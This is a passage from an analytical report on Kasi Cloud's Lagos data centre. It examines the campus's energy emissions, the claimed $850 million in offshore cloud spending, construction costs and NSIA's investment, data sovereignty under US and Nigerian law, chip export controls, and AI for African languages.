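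Kenya is the stronger competitor because its grid runs mostly on geothermal, hydroelectric and wind power. Schneider Electric (2024), which supplied equipment to the iXAfrica data centre in Nairobi, advertises this renewable supply. Nairobi is also cooler than Lagos, so the same computers need less energy for cooling. A hyperscaler with a climate target could run the first hall's load there with about a fifth of the emissions of gas engines in Lekki.

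The full Kasi campus would emit about 700,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year if it ran on gas alone, not counting methane leaks from wells and pipelines. Other developers are also considering gas. Igwe (2026) reported in *COP31* that in March 2026 Tetracore Energy Group announced a data centre in Nigeria with its own gas plant. The article is about the UN climate chief's appeal to AI companies to use renewables instead.

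## Would local hosting keep $850 million a year in Nigeria?

Kasi Cloud's economic argument is that foreign cloud providers take money out of Nigeria that local data centres could keep there. In its launch release, Kasi Cloud promised "a sovereign, AI-ready home" for $850 million a year in offshore cloud spending. The cost of foreign cloud was also a central theme at the ceremony, according to Nairametrics. Written out, the argument has four premises:

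1. Nigerians spend about $850 million a year on foreign cloud services.
2. Data centres in Nigeria can replace those services.
3. Customers will switch.
4. The money will then stay in Nigeria.

### Where the $850 million comes from

Nairametrics attributed the figure to an estimate by Kasi Cloud, but it was circulating almost a year before the ceremony. At the launch of MTN Cloud on 30 June 2025, Lynda Saint-Nwafor, the head of MTN Nigeria's business division, told reporters that hyperscalers take $600 million to $850 million out of the country every year. MTN Cloud competes with those hyperscalers. Aimuengheuwa (2025), in *How MTN is Reclaiming Nigeria's Cloud and $850 Million Capital Flight*, quotes her but gives no method for the estimate, and neither does BusinessDay's report on the launch.

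Later accounts give only the top of her range. The Guardian Nigeria's *M'East crisis exposes costly weakness in Nigeria's cloud economy* attributes the $850 million to "industry data" and adds that Saint-Nwafor confirmed it, although she may well be its original source. ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria launches national cloud taskforce* repeats the figure without a source. BusinessDay attributes an older estimate of $450 million to Aderemi Adejumo, the managing director of Cloudflex, another company that sells cloud services in Nigeria.

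| Estimate | Year | What it covers | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million | Undated | Foreign cloud services | Adejumo of Cloudflex |
| $600–850 million | 2024 | Foreign cloud, or all cloud | Saint-Nwafor of MTN |
| $1.03 billion | 2025 | All cloud services | Mordor Intelligence |
| $1.63 billion | 2025 | Public cloud | Statista |
| $500 million | 2025 | Rented servers, storage and networks only | Statista |
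| $288 million | 2025 | Data centre market, not defined | Unnamed "industry projections" |

It isn't clear what Saint-Nwafor was counting. She is quoted as saying the money leaves Nigeria, but BusinessDay reported the same range as Nigerian businesses' total cloud spending in 2024. The second reading fits Mordor's estimate better. Counting back from $1.03 billion in 2025 at Mordor's expected growth rate of about 26% a year gives roughly $820 million for the whole market in 2024, including local providers. If Mordor is right, $850 million can't all have gone abroad, but it could have if Statista's larger estimate is closer.

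Only about $500 million of Statista's total is infrastructure as a service, meaning rented servers, storage and networks. Much of the rest of a public cloud market is software that customers use over the internet, such as email and accounting programs. A Lagos law firm that pays Microsoft for email and word processing can't replace them by renting a server in Lekki.

The $288 million comes from allAfrica's *Nigeria's Data Centre Market to Exceed $1bn* (2026), which forecasts more than $1 billion by 2031. This figure and the $850 million measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The $850 million is cloud spending, which is what customers pay for computing, wherever the computers are. Estimates of a data centre market usually cover either what operators invest in their sites or what tenants pay them, and the article doesn't specify which its figure covers. A Nigerian startup's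 payments to Amazon for servers in Ireland count as cloud spending but not as part of Nigeria's data centre market.

The $850 million figure is a guess by a competitor of the foreign providers, and is probably near the top of the plausible range. It is the right order of magnitude for all cloud spending, but $500 million is a better starting point for estimating the part that could move to local servers.

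### What a colocation hall can replace

A company that uses Amazon's cloud can start a server in a few minutes, add a database, spread traffic over several machines and stop paying when it deletes them. In a colocation hall, it would have to buy servers, install software that divides them into virtual machines, set up storage and backups, and employ people to fix faults at night, which few startups would want to do.

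The substitute for Amazon is therefore a local cloud provider, which may rent space from a landlord like Kasi Cloud. NSIA says Kasi's data centre provides cloud computing and storage as well as colocation, but Agogbua described a business that rents out space in his interview with Okonji. He invited even competitors who can't build fast enough to "come to Kasi to take a space".

Several local clouds already exist. MTN Cloud lets customers create and resize their own servers online. AFRICLOUD's Lagos region offers virtual and dedicated servers, storage, backups and a programming interface, according to Ajao's *AFRICLOUD Opens Lagos Region*. It runs from a carrier-neutral data centre in the city's central business district, so it is not hosted at Kasi LOS1. UniCloud Africa hosts its cloud and a GPU rental service with Open Access Data Centres, IT Pulse reports.

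These cover the basic parts, but the large foreign cloud providers also sell dozens of managed services, such as databases that the provider tunes and repairs. A customer whose software depends on these services has to rewrite some of that software before moving. Bento, a payroll company, moved to the Nigerian provider Nobus but left its load balancers and some other components on Amazon. Its former chief executive, Ebun Okunbajo, called what remained minimal, so a partial move can still shift most of a customer's spending to the new provider.

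The size of Kasi LOS1's first hall also limits how much of the $850 million it could keep in Nigeria. Jayaram, Bennici and colleagues (2025), in *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics*, an article from the consultancy McKinsey, put the price of ordinary servers at about $10,000 per kilowatt. The hall could hold 5.5 MW of them, which would cost $55 million, or $11 million a year if they last five years. In the article's Kenyan example, servers make up 50 to 70% of the monthly cost of an ordinary workload, and rent and electricity make up the rest. At those shares, the full hall would cost its tenants $16 million to $22 million a year. Even if they sold the computing at three times that cost, they would take in $47 million to $66 million a year, at most 8% of the $850 million.

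On the same assumptions, the finished building could support about $270 million to $380 million in sales. Replacing most of the foreign spending would take several buildings of that size.

### Would customers switch?

The exchange rate is the best reason to switch. The naira fell from 471 to the dollar in early 2023 to about 1,530 at the end of June 2025. BusinessDay calculated that this raised a $1,000 cloud bill from ₦471,000 to ₦1.53 million.

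Amazon began to accept naira in January 2025, but Saint-Nwafor distinguished between charging in naira and pricing in naira. If Amazon sets a price of $1,000 and converts it to naira at the day's rate, the customer still bears the whole risk of a devaluation. MTN sets its prices in naira and promised to be 15 to 20% cheaper than the international providers. Its prices will still follow the dollar eventually, but customers' bills would not jump overnight.

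AFRICLOUD also offers prices and invoices in naira, according to its own sponsored article. Its announcements of the Lagos region list no prices, so they aren't enough for a comparison with MTN or Amazon. MTN's discount is a promise made at launch, and how much customers save depends on which Amazon services they would otherwise buy.

Okunbajo's figures suggest a much larger saving. Bento's bill was ₦4.9 million a year after the move, over 90% less than the ₦6 million a month that its Amazon bill would soon have reached. But the Amazon figure is a projection, Bento kept part of its system on Amazon, and companies often delete unused servers when they move. Bento's case is therefore good evidence that switching can save money, but not of how much companies typically save.

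Local hosting also offers speed to services that answer users in real time. AFRICLOUD measured what it calls best-case round trips from its Lagos servers of 0.2 milliseconds within the city, about 10 to Abuja and 17 to Kano. Local hosting also protects against cuts to undersea cables, which have left Nigerian banks unable to reach data they kept abroad.

Foreign providers can respond, however. Google has given more than $5 million in funding and cloud credits through its African startup programme since 2018, and founders have little reason to leave until their free credits run out. MTN copied the idea with a 12-week programme and up to ₦100 million in grants and incentives. Large companies may also hesitate to move a working system to a provider with a short record, whatever the discount, though rules will require some of them to host locally.

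The government could be the biggest new customer. According to Nairametrics, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, the head of NITDA, said the government had invested more than ₦3.8 trillion (about $2.5 billion at the mid-2025 exchange rate) in IT infrastructure since 2023. He wants to direct more of this spending towards local cloud. A new federal policy would also create an Anchor Capacity Fund to underwrite a basic level of government demand, according to *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), a client note by the law firm Templars.

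Government contracts would help fill data halls in Lagos but would do less to reduce spending abroad. Federal institutions often keep their systems on their own premises, according to NITDA's *National Cloud Investment Strategy* (2026). When a ministry moves from a server room in Abuja to a cloud in Lagos, Nigeria's spending on foreign providers does not fall.

### What would still leave the country

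If a Nigerian bank moves $1 million of yearly spending from Amazon to a local cloud and gets MTN's discount, it pays $800,000 to $850,000 instead, and the saving is a real gain. If the local provider spends half its revenue on servers, rent and electricity (an assumption for illustration), the cost shares from Jayaram and colleagues imply that $200,000 to $300,000 of the bank's money goes on servers, nearly all of them imported.

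That leaves at most $700,000 to $800,000 in Nigeria, and other payments reduce it further. The provider may owe licence fees to foreign software companies, although it can avoid some of them by using free software. Some of the rent pays for imported generators, chillers and batteries, since very few data centre components are made in Africa. More money leaves the country with AI hosting, because GPUs are expensive and servers account for 60 to 80% of the hosting cost.

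Profits may leave Nigeria too. MTN Nigeria belongs mostly to a South African group, AFRICLOUD operates from Lisbon and Johannesburg, the investment firm Actis put $100 million into Rack Centre, and Kasi Cloud has investors in the United States. Foreign investors bring dollars in at the start and expect to take more out later. NITDA acknowledges in its strategy that large investors set conditions, including certainty that they can take profits out of the country.

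The argument is weakest for Kasi Cloud's plan for its upper floors. Agogbua wants Amazon, Google and Microsoft as tenants, and Jayaram and colleagues expect hyperscalers in Africa to rent from colocation companies more often than they build. If Amazon leased a floor in Lekki, its Nigerian customers would get faster service without changing their software, but they would still pay Amazon. Nigeria would gain the rent and electricity payments, which make up 35 to 45% of the hosting cost for ordinary servers and 15 to 35% for AI, but the rest of the bill would go where it goes now.

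Local hosting would therefore keep some money in Nigeria, and more if the cloud provider is Nigerian as well as the building. It would keep the claimed $850 million only if all customers moved, every foreign service had a local substitute and the servers cost nothing.

### What the campus would cost

A new data centre commonly costs $9 million to $15 million per megawatt of IT load, excluding tenants' servers. In Lagos, Rack Centre's LGS2 cost $10 million per megawatt. MTN spent about $100 million on the first 4.5 MW at Dabengwa, or $22 million per megawatt, though a first phase often includes infrastructure that later phases share.

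| Part of the project | IT load | Cost at $9 million per MW | Cost at $15 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hall | 5.5 MW | $50 million | $83 million |
| Finished Kasi LOS1 | 32 MW | $288 million | $480 million |
| Planned campus | 100 MW | $900 million | $1.5 billion |

The $250 million that Kasi Cloud announced in 2022 would buy 17 to 28 MW at these prices, which is not enough to complete the first building.

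The project probably grew while headlines kept citing the same budget. An early version of NSIA's *Project Kasi* page describes a 20 MW data centre. At that size, $250 million is $12.5 million per megawatt, well inside the normal range. The later version gives about 22 MW per building and 90 MW for the campus, which suggests four buildings. Kasi Cloud now advertises 32 MW per building and 100 MW for the campus. The later page puts the first phase at 4.5 MW of powered capacity, 1 MW less than the company does.

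In December 2025 Agogbua told Okonji that the company had put "tens of millions of dollars so far into the facility". That is in line with the cost of a first hall and far below $250 million. It may be a little low, because the company had also bought the land, put up the building and installed a substation. Agogbua said Kasi Cloud builds more cheaply than others but didn't give a cost per megawatt.

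He also said the company was about to begin another phase of fundraising, this time with institutions that finance African development and investors in digital infrastructure. Five months before the ceremony, the company therefore still had to raise most of the money for the campus.

### How much NSIA has at stake

The wealth fund's exposure is small next to the project, and most of it is a loan. The audited accounts, NSIA's *Special Purpose US Dollar Consolidated and Separate Financial Statements*, show what it held at the end of 2025:

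| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in Kasi Cloud | $6.24 million | $0.53 million |
| Long-term loan to Kasi Cloud | $13.93 million | $15.46 million |
| Short-term loan, secured by a deposit | $2.82 million | Repaid |

The long-term loan began in April 2022 and falls due in April 2029. NSIA initially lent $8 million as notes it could convert into shares, and appears to have added $2 million in 2024. The interest rate is 7.5% plus a US benchmark rate. Since the balance is well above the $10 million lent, Kasi Cloud has probably been adding interest to the debt instead of paying it, which is common before a building generates income.

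The fall in the value of the shares is more striking, as NSIA marked them down by about 91% in a single year. In *NSIA Under Scrutiny*, an article for the business site MoneyCentral, Augie (2026) took this as a sign that the project had stalled and pointed out that the news page on Kasi's website had had no new posts since 2022. That was too pessimistic about the construction, since reporters had toured the building in January and the ceremony took place a month after the article.

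A milder explanation is that NSIA values unlisted companies like this one mainly on revenue and profit margins, and a data centre without customers has neither. But NSIA presumably used the same method a year earlier, when it arrived at a value of over $6 million, and it does not explain in its accounts what changed. NSIA seems more confident about its loans. It set aside only $0.69 million for possible losses on all $29.9 million of its loans of this type.

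The accounts do not give NSIA's percentage stake in Kasi Cloud. It is probably below 20%, because they list the company as a financial investment rather than an associate, and associate status normally starts at 20% ownership. Aminu Umar-Sadiq, who signed these accounts in March 2026, called the building "AI-ready and open for business" in May. The accounts and his statement can both be accurate, since a building can be ready for tenants while its owner's shares are worth little.

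### Demand forecasts and the risk of empty halls

Jayaram and colleagues expect demand for data centres in Africa to grow from about 0.4 GW to between 1.5 and 2.2 GW by 2030. Their chart covers the five leading markets: Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. The lower figure assumes that companies move more of their work to the cloud and people use more video, games and mobile money. The higher figure also assumes that AI spreads from trials into everyday use and that governments carry out their plans for digital services. They compared the lower scenario with Brazil and the higher one with India, so the forecast partly assumes that African markets will develop as those countries' markets did.

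BusinessDay quoted Agogbua as attributing the 1.9 GW estimate to NITDA. It is for Nigeria alone, yet it is almost as large as the higher forecast for all five countries. NITDA's investment strategy, published three months after Agogbua cited the figure, does not contain it. The agency had not settled how much capacity Nigeria already had, and it plans to publish a numerical target by the end of 2027. The estimate may come from another NITDA document or speech.

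Agogbua described the 1.9 GW as what Nigeria would need to be adequately digitised, which does not guarantee that anyone will pay for it. At $9 million to $15 million per megawatt, that much capacity would cost $17 billion to $29 billion. According to ITWeb Africa, the federal cloud policy aims for $750 million in private investment, which would buy 50 to 83 MW at the same rates.

Operators who build ahead of demand can lose a lot of money. Jayaram and colleagues found that African data centres are sometimes only about 40% full, compared with averages of 70 to 80% elsewhere. The head of an East African colocation company told them that newer operators had unused capacity and were making losses in their first years. Established operators can charge more because customers rarely move, while newcomers have to offer discounts.

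If Kasi Cloud's first hall were 40% full, it would have 2.2 MW of paying tenants. The building cost would then be $23 million to $38 million per megawatt rented, compared with $12 million to $20 million if the hall were 75% full. Kasi Cloud couldn't pass that difference on to customers while Rack Centre and MTN have space to sell nearby.

Jayaram and colleagues recommend building in small stages with a large tenant signed up first. Kasi Cloud is equipping one hall at a time, which limits its losses if tenants are slow to arrive, but it has not named a large tenant. Planning a 100 MW campus does little harm as long as the company waits for customers before building the rest. Those customers may come, because Jayaram and colleagues think Lagos is one of the few African cities where demand could justify a full hyperscale cloud region.

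### Permanent jobs

There is little evidence on jobs. The early version of NSIA's project page predicted at least 100 direct and indirect jobs from the 20 MW data centre. This total includes suppliers' employees and construction workers, who leave when the building is finished. NSIA didn't estimate the number of permanent jobs in the building, which must be lower. Even if all 100 were permanent, the $250 million project would have cost $2.5 million per job.

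The usual reply is that most of the jobs a data centre creates are at the companies that use it. NITDA expects cloud services to create work in cloud engineering, cybersecurity and data science, but it has no baseline yet. It intends to set one with the labour ministry and the national statistics bureau by 2027, and a target by the end of 2028.

The number of those jobs in Nigeria will depend on the provider. MTN needs engineers and sales staff in Lagos, and Kasi Cloud trains its own technicians. AFRICLOUD automates all of its server setup, so a customer in Kano can rent a server in Lagos without creating work for anyone in either city.

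## What "sovereign" infrastructure means

Kasi Cloud promised its customers a "sovereign" place to store their data. Another cloud platform in Lekki is also described as "sovereign". The Nigerian company 21st Century Technologies is installing that platform with China Mobile International, an arm of a Chinese state-owned operator, according to Telecompaper's *China Mobile and 21st Century Technologies form partnership at Lekki data centre*.

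Abdullahi, the head of NITDA, told a forum in Lagos that digital sovereignty means Nigeria has enough capacity and control to keep essential services running through a disruption from outside. He said it does not require the country to cut itself off from global technology or build every system itself (THISDAY's *CBN, NITDA Advance Sovereign Cloud Implementation, Data Localisation* (2026)). This definition covers who can interrupt a service, but customers also worry about who can read their data, and different people often hold those two powers.

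### Six layers of control

1. **Location.** The country where the storage devices stand. This is data residency.
2. **Law.** The governments that can order someone to hand over data or stop a service.
3. **Building.** The owner can lock the doors or cut the power, but normally can't read a tenant's encrypted disks.
4. **Operation.** Whoever runs the cloud software and holds the administrator accounts can usually copy data, and can close a customer's account.
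5. **Chips.** The companies that design and make them, and the governments that control their export.
6. **Models.** The developers who choose an AI model's training data and can change or withdraw it. They can't easily withdraw an open model that a customer has already downloaded.

In 2025 three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, proposed a shorter version for AI computing. They asked where the data centre is, which country its cloud provider comes from, and which country its AI chips come from. Most countries that buy this technology rather than make it will probably do well on the first question and badly on the other two.

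NITDA takes a similar view in its *National Cloud Computing Guideline 2026* (2026), under which infrastructure does not count as sovereign "solely on the basis of physical location, ownership structure, or commercial description". It must also meet requirements on jurisdiction, operational control, security, auditing and resilience. In NITDA's terms, Kasi Cloud's use of "sovereign" was a commercial description. NITDA approved the guideline in August, three months after the Kasi ceremony, and has until the end of March 2027 to publish how it will certify cloud providers.

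### Three tenants in Lekki

The layers are easier to see in particular cases. The first two below are hypothetical.

| Layer | Nigerian bank's own servers in Kasi LOS1 | American cloud provider on a rented floor there | China Mobile International's cloud at 21st Century's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Lagos | Lagos | Lagos |
| Law | Nigerian, and American in some investigations | Nigerian and American | Nigerian, and possibly Chinese |
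| Building | Kasi Cloud | Kasi Cloud | 21st Century Technologies |
| Operation | The bank | The American provider | Division of work not published |
| Chips | Foreign | Foreign | Not announced |
| Models | The bank's choice | The provider's, or the customer's choice | Not announced |

The bank has the most control of the three. Its staff hold the passwords and encryption keys. Kasi Cloud, its landlord, has some American investors but no ordinary way to read the bank's disks. The bank still depends on foreign suppliers for servers and probably for its core banking software.

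American law can reach the bank too. Since 2001, US authorities have been able to subpoena a foreign bank that keeps a correspondent account in the United States (an account at an American bank, used mainly for dollar payments) for records related to that account. Since January 2021, they have also been able, in certain investigations, to demand records of any account at the foreign bank, including records it stores abroad. Moving servers from Dublin to Lekki therefore doesn't put the records out of reach, and a bank that refuses to hand them over may lose its access to dollars.

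In the Chinese partnership, China Mobile International's access to customers' data depends largely on who holds the administrator accounts. Wale Ajisebutu, who heads 21st Century Technologies, described the partnership as a combination of his company's infrastructure and China Mobile International's products. The Chinese company may have little access if it only supplies software and Ajisebutu's engineers run the platform, but it could have a lot if it administers the platform remotely.

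China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to data abroad, but a Chinese state-owned company would find it hard to refuse a request. A Nigerian customer worried only about American warrants might still prefer this cloud, but one who wants no foreign government involved would need to see the contract and the list of people with access.

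### How an American warrant could reach Lagos

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute with Microsoft, which had argued that an American warrant did not cover emails it stored in Ireland. Under the act, a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores it.

Suppose an American provider rents a floor of Kasi LOS1 and a Nigerian logistics company stores its email there. An American prosecutor investigating a fraud could get a warrant from a US judge and serve it on the provider in the United States. The provider's staff would then copy the mailbox over the network without anyone entering the building, and Kasi Cloud would probably never know.

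The act gives American officials only limited access to data in the centre. Prosecutors generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to obtain the contents of emails. The provider can challenge the order, but the act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. Nigeria is not known to have one, so a provider in Lagos would have to rely on general principles of respect for foreign law, which are less predictable.

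Such orders also seem to be rare for business customers. Amazon says that since 2020 it has not given the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States in response to a request. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened.

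NITDA's guideline allows foreign governments access to sovereign data only under Nigeria's data protection law and through mutual legal assistance treaties or similar agreements. Nigeria and the United States have such a treaty, under which an American prosecutor would ask the Nigerian government for help. An American provider that received a CLOUD Act order for sovereign data could therefore be unable to comply with both countries' rules.

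Encryption can reduce the problem. If only the customer holds the keys, the provider can only hand over scrambled data. This works well for backups but is harder for a live database or an AI model, because ordinary cloud computers have to decrypt data to work on it.

### What Nigerian law requires

Chambers' *Data Localisation in Nigeria* explains that no single Nigerian law requires all data to stay in the country. It distinguishes residency, which is where data is stored, from localisation, which is a legal duty to keep it there. A company that chooses to store its records in Lagos and sends encrypted copies abroad has residency without localisation.

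The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 allows companies to send personal data abroad if the destination protects it adequately or the company uses recognised safeguards, such as contract terms. For example, a Lagos clothing shop can lawfully keep its customer list in Ireland.

A narrower duty dates from 2019, when NITDA's guidelines on local content required local hosting of sovereign data.

In its May release, Kasi Cloud cited a National Cloud Policy 2025 as a mandate for local hosting, but the policy was probably still a draft. The information page of NITDA's *National Cloud Policy 2025* (2025) labels it "First Review", lists its identifier as "TBC" and gives no approval or effective date, although NITDA classed the policy as mandatory.

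Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the 2025 cloud policy took effect. Oke (2026), in *Regulatory Localisation And Digital Infrastructure*, treated it as binding in February, and ITPulse's *NITDA DG explains Nigerian National Cloud Policy at Datacloud Global Congress 2026* (2026) called it "newly enacted" in June. Chambers, however, lists only the 2019 cloud policy among the rules that apply. The best evidence that the 2025 policy had not taken effect came in August, when, according to Templars, the government released a new policy to replace the 2019 one. If the 2025 policy had been in force, the new policy would have replaced it instead.

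Even if the 2025 policy had been in force, it would not have required most businesses to host their data locally. It covered federal institutions and their suppliers, plus private data that the government designated as strategic.

The National Digital Cloud Policy, released on 17 August 2026, took effect immediately except for its sovereignty provisions, which need the president's approval. No decision had been announced by early December. The policy sorts sovereign data into four levels. Level 4 data, such as national security information, would have to stay in Nigeria under encryption keys that the government controls. Level 3 data, which includes regulated health and financial data, would have to be stored in Nigeria but could be sent to approved environments for processing. Level 2 data could use a mix of local and foreign hosting with NITDA's permission, and Level 1 data is public information.

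An agency that wants sovereign status for its data would have to show that no less restrictive measure would protect the national interest. The rules would apply to the data regardless of the provider's nationality, so an American company on a floor of Kasi LOS1 could qualify to host it. Commercial data is free to move, as the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy stressed in *Federal Government Unveils National Digital Cloud Policy to Drive Investment, Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

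NITDA's guideline is stricter in places and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers corporate as well as government data, and puts the internal records of small businesses at Level 2. One clause keeps sovereign data at Level 2 and above in Nigeria by default, but a later passage lets Level 2 data go abroad with consent or on another lawful basis. Whether a small company is affected depends on what "sovereign data" means, and the term is not in NITDA's list of definitions. NITDA plans to publish detailed instructions on data residency within a year of the start date.

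The guideline also favours local suppliers. Federal bodies may use a foreign cloud provider only if NITDA confirms that no local one can do the job, or if the provider earns provisional "indigenous" status through investment in Nigeria. It is unclear whether renting a floor would be enough to earn that status. A cloud provider with any government investment counts as indigenous, so NSIA's small stake could help Kasi Cloud qualify if the company sold its own cloud services.

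| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What has to stay in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act 2023 | In force | Nothing in general; transfers need safeguards |
| National Cloud Policy 2025 | Probably never in force | Federal bodies' most sensitive data and some designated private data |
| National Digital Cloud Policy | In force, except the sovereignty part | Designated government and regulated data, if the president approves |
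| NITDA's cloud guideline | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Sensitive data by default, and banks' financial data "primarily" |
| Central bank circular | Data rule takes effect 1 January 2027 | Payment transaction data |

### The payment data deadline

The central bank's rule is the firmest of these. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Introduction of Market Structure Requirements, Data Localisation, Ultimate Beneficial Ownership Disclosure* (2026), a circular dated 15 June, requires payment transaction data generated in Nigeria to be "stored and managed in Nigeria". It applies to banks, mobile money operators, payment processors and other licensed payment companies. The central bank may sanction those that don't comply.

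"Managed" is harder to interpret than "stored". The circular does not define payment transaction data and gives no instructions on backups, processing abroad or remote administration, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s CBN Requires Local Storage of Payment Data by 2027* (2026). This hardly matters for a bank with its own servers and staff in Lagos. But an American provider might store every record in Lekki while engineers in Seattle or Dublin administer the system. Whether that counts as managing the data in Nigeria could determine whether banks can use the provider.

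Rakiya Yusuf, who directs payments supervision at the central bank, has told institutions to account for logs, audit trails and metadata too. NITDA's guideline lets certified cloud providers send metadata abroad for support and security, but stricter rules from other regulators take precedence.

Oeil d'Afrique's *Centres de données au Nigeria* (2026) reports that the date was still in place at the end of November. There may be some flexibility. THISDAY reported that Yusuf has invited institutions with genuine migration or contract problems to submit compliance plans. She did not promise extensions.

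### American chips in Nigerian buildings

Almost any AI hall in Lagos would depend on chips designed by American companies, so the US government could restrict the supply. It nearly did with a rule published in January 2025, which would have limited most countries, including Nigeria, to about 50,000 H100-class GPUs each through 2027, with exceptions for companies that won special approval. One Rubin GPU is equivalent to roughly four H100s, so the limit would have been about 12,500 Rubin GPUs. That is close to the upper estimate for a finished Kasi LOS1, so that building alone could have used Nigeria's whole allowance.

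In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the US Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. This left controls from 2023, which require a licence to export the most advanced chips to China and a list of other countries. Nigeria is not on that list. At the end of 2025, a Nigerian-owned company could usually buy NVIDIA's best chips without a licence, provided they weren't for a forbidden user or purpose.

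Those controls also cover companies outside the listed countries if their parent company is based in China. China Mobile International would therefore need a licence to install such chips in Lekki, while a Nigerian bank nearby would not. If 21st Century Technologies bought the chips itself, it would matter who would use them. Chinese chips are an alternative, but they have their own legal problems, which also affect Zambia. Washington changed its chip rules in 2022, 2023 and 2025, so a Nigerian buyer planning several years ahead can't assume the present terms will last.

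A cut-off would probably do harm gradually. Installed GPUs would keep working, but their owners would have trouble getting replacements, newer models and perhaps software support. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or GPU memory in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate, the 1,270 Rubin GPUs that might fit in the first Kasi hall would have about 115 such faults a year. Not every fault requires a new part, so the hall could run for years, though with fewer and older chips.

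A cloud provider can stop a service much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. By Abdullahi's test of keeping services running, who operates the cloud matters more urgently than who makes the chips. A Nigerian operator with American GPUs would have time to adjust to new export rules, but a company that rents everything from an American cloud may have no time to prepare for a suspension.

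### Would African languages be lost?

Agogbua's case for local infrastructure is partly cultural. Before the ceremony, he argued that future AI models may represent African languages, commerce and history poorly if the continent doesn't build its own infrastructure and AI industry. "Will the brain that will run the future be on our soil?" he asked, according to The Issues Magazine. "Or are we going to be renting it?"

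His worry about language is reasonable. AI models learn mostly from text and recordings, and far less of either is online in Hausa or Igbo than in English. A developer in San Francisco may not notice that a model confuses two Yoruba words that differ only in tone, or may decide that fixing the error is not worth the money.

But most of this argument is about people and data. Agogbua himself said that "those coding the model" should be in Yaba (the technology district of Lagos), Abuja, Enugu and Kano. They can work there while their GPUs are somewhere else. In September 2025 Nigeria's communications ministry released N-ATLaS, a model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. The Nigerian company Awarri built it by training Llama 3, an open model from Meta in California, to handle local languages.

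A Nigerian team with good recordings and rented GPUs in Frankfurt would probably make a better Igbo model than an American team in Lekki with neither. Recording speakers and paying translators would help the language more than spending the same money on a data hall, because a new building adds no Igbo text to the internet.

The data centre can indirectly help people building AI in Nigeria. Local GPUs may be easier to pay for, and foreign companies that come to Lagos may hire and train Nigerians. Agogbua wants policymakers to let these companies in easily but "require them to have us working on it". The government could attach that jobs condition to any investment incentive.

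Local computing is more necessary when training data cannot leave the country. Suppose a hospital in Kano has thousands of hours of recorded consultations in Hausa. If the law requires the recordings to stay in Nigeria, a developer who wants to train a medical speech model on them has to use GPUs in Nigeria. Stricter data localisation rules would make such cases more common and create some of the demand for AI halls that Kasi Cloud hopes to serve.

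Agogbua's question about renting the "brain" is separate from the language argument. A foreign company could offer an AI service with excellent Hausa and still raise the price or withdraw the service. In allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026), Abdullahi made a related point about AI systems that influence who gets credit or health care. Running an open model on Nigerian-operated servers would deal with that risk, even if foreigners trained the model.

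### The case for and against localisation

Abdullahi argues that unrestricted foreign access to financial, health or intelligence records would make Nigeria economically and politically vulnerable. The central bank also wants to monitor the payments system more closely and make it more resilient. Localisation also serves an industrial purpose by guaranteeing customers for local data centres. Operators such as Kasi Cloud and MTN benefit from the policy, so their support for it is not neutral.

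The most immediate objection is cost. allAfrica reported that a large migration could cost a mid-sized fintech company tens of millions of naira in computing, storage and network services, though ₦50 million was only about $37,000 at the official rate in late October 2026. Redesigning the software, testing it and training staff are extra, and may well cost more. Oke replies that local hosting protects companies from a falling naira. For some companies, the move will therefore pay for itself. But those companies already had a reason to move, so the mandate mainly affects companies that would lose money by moving.

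A mandate also weakens customers' bargaining position, because a bank that can threaten to move to Amazon will get a better price in Lagos than one that is legally barred from leaving. Industry executives believe there is enough local capacity for the transition, but named prices, specialised skills and the security of fibre cables as possible constraints.

Another objection is that local storage makes it easier for the Nigerian state to access data. Some supporters see this as an advantage, and Oke lists lawful access among the reasons for localisation. NITDA's guideline requires federal bodies to have a data-sharing agreement, a court order or other lawful authority to access each other's data, but this safeguard doesn't cover a private company's servers.

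Where a bank keeps its servers probably makes little difference to state access. In 2020 the central bank obtained a court order to freeze accounts linked to the #EndSARS protests against police violence. It could do so because it supervises the banks, wherever they keep their records. The objection is stronger for a messaging service or an opposition newspaper's email. A foreign provider with no office in Nigeria can ignore an improper demand, while the police can visit the staff of a data centre in Lekki. Localisation protects such users from foreign governments but exposes them more to their own, which may leave a Nigerian journalist worse off. The August policy avoids most of this problem by leaving commercial data alone.

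Outages are the most important objection for payments. Nigerians made 11.2 billion electronic payments in 2024, or about 1.3 million an hour, so even a short failure affects many people. Migration is risky. When several large Nigerian banks replaced their core software in autumn 2024, some customers could not use their accounts for days. After migration, the data may be stored in one city, on a power grid that fails several times a year.

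Foreign hosting fails too, as it did when damage to undersea cables cut banks off from their own records. Neither arrangement is clearly more reliable. Lamido Yuguda, a deputy governor of the central bank, conceded that localisation alone does not guarantee security, and said institutions still need business continuity and disaster recovery plans.

The safest plan would combine the two, with the main system in Lagos, a second one in another Nigerian city, and an encrypted copy abroad whose keys stay in Nigeria. NITDA's word "primarily" seems to allow the foreign copy. The central bank's circular does not mention backups, so a bank that wants one abroad should ask before 1 January.

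## Zambia's agreement with Huawei

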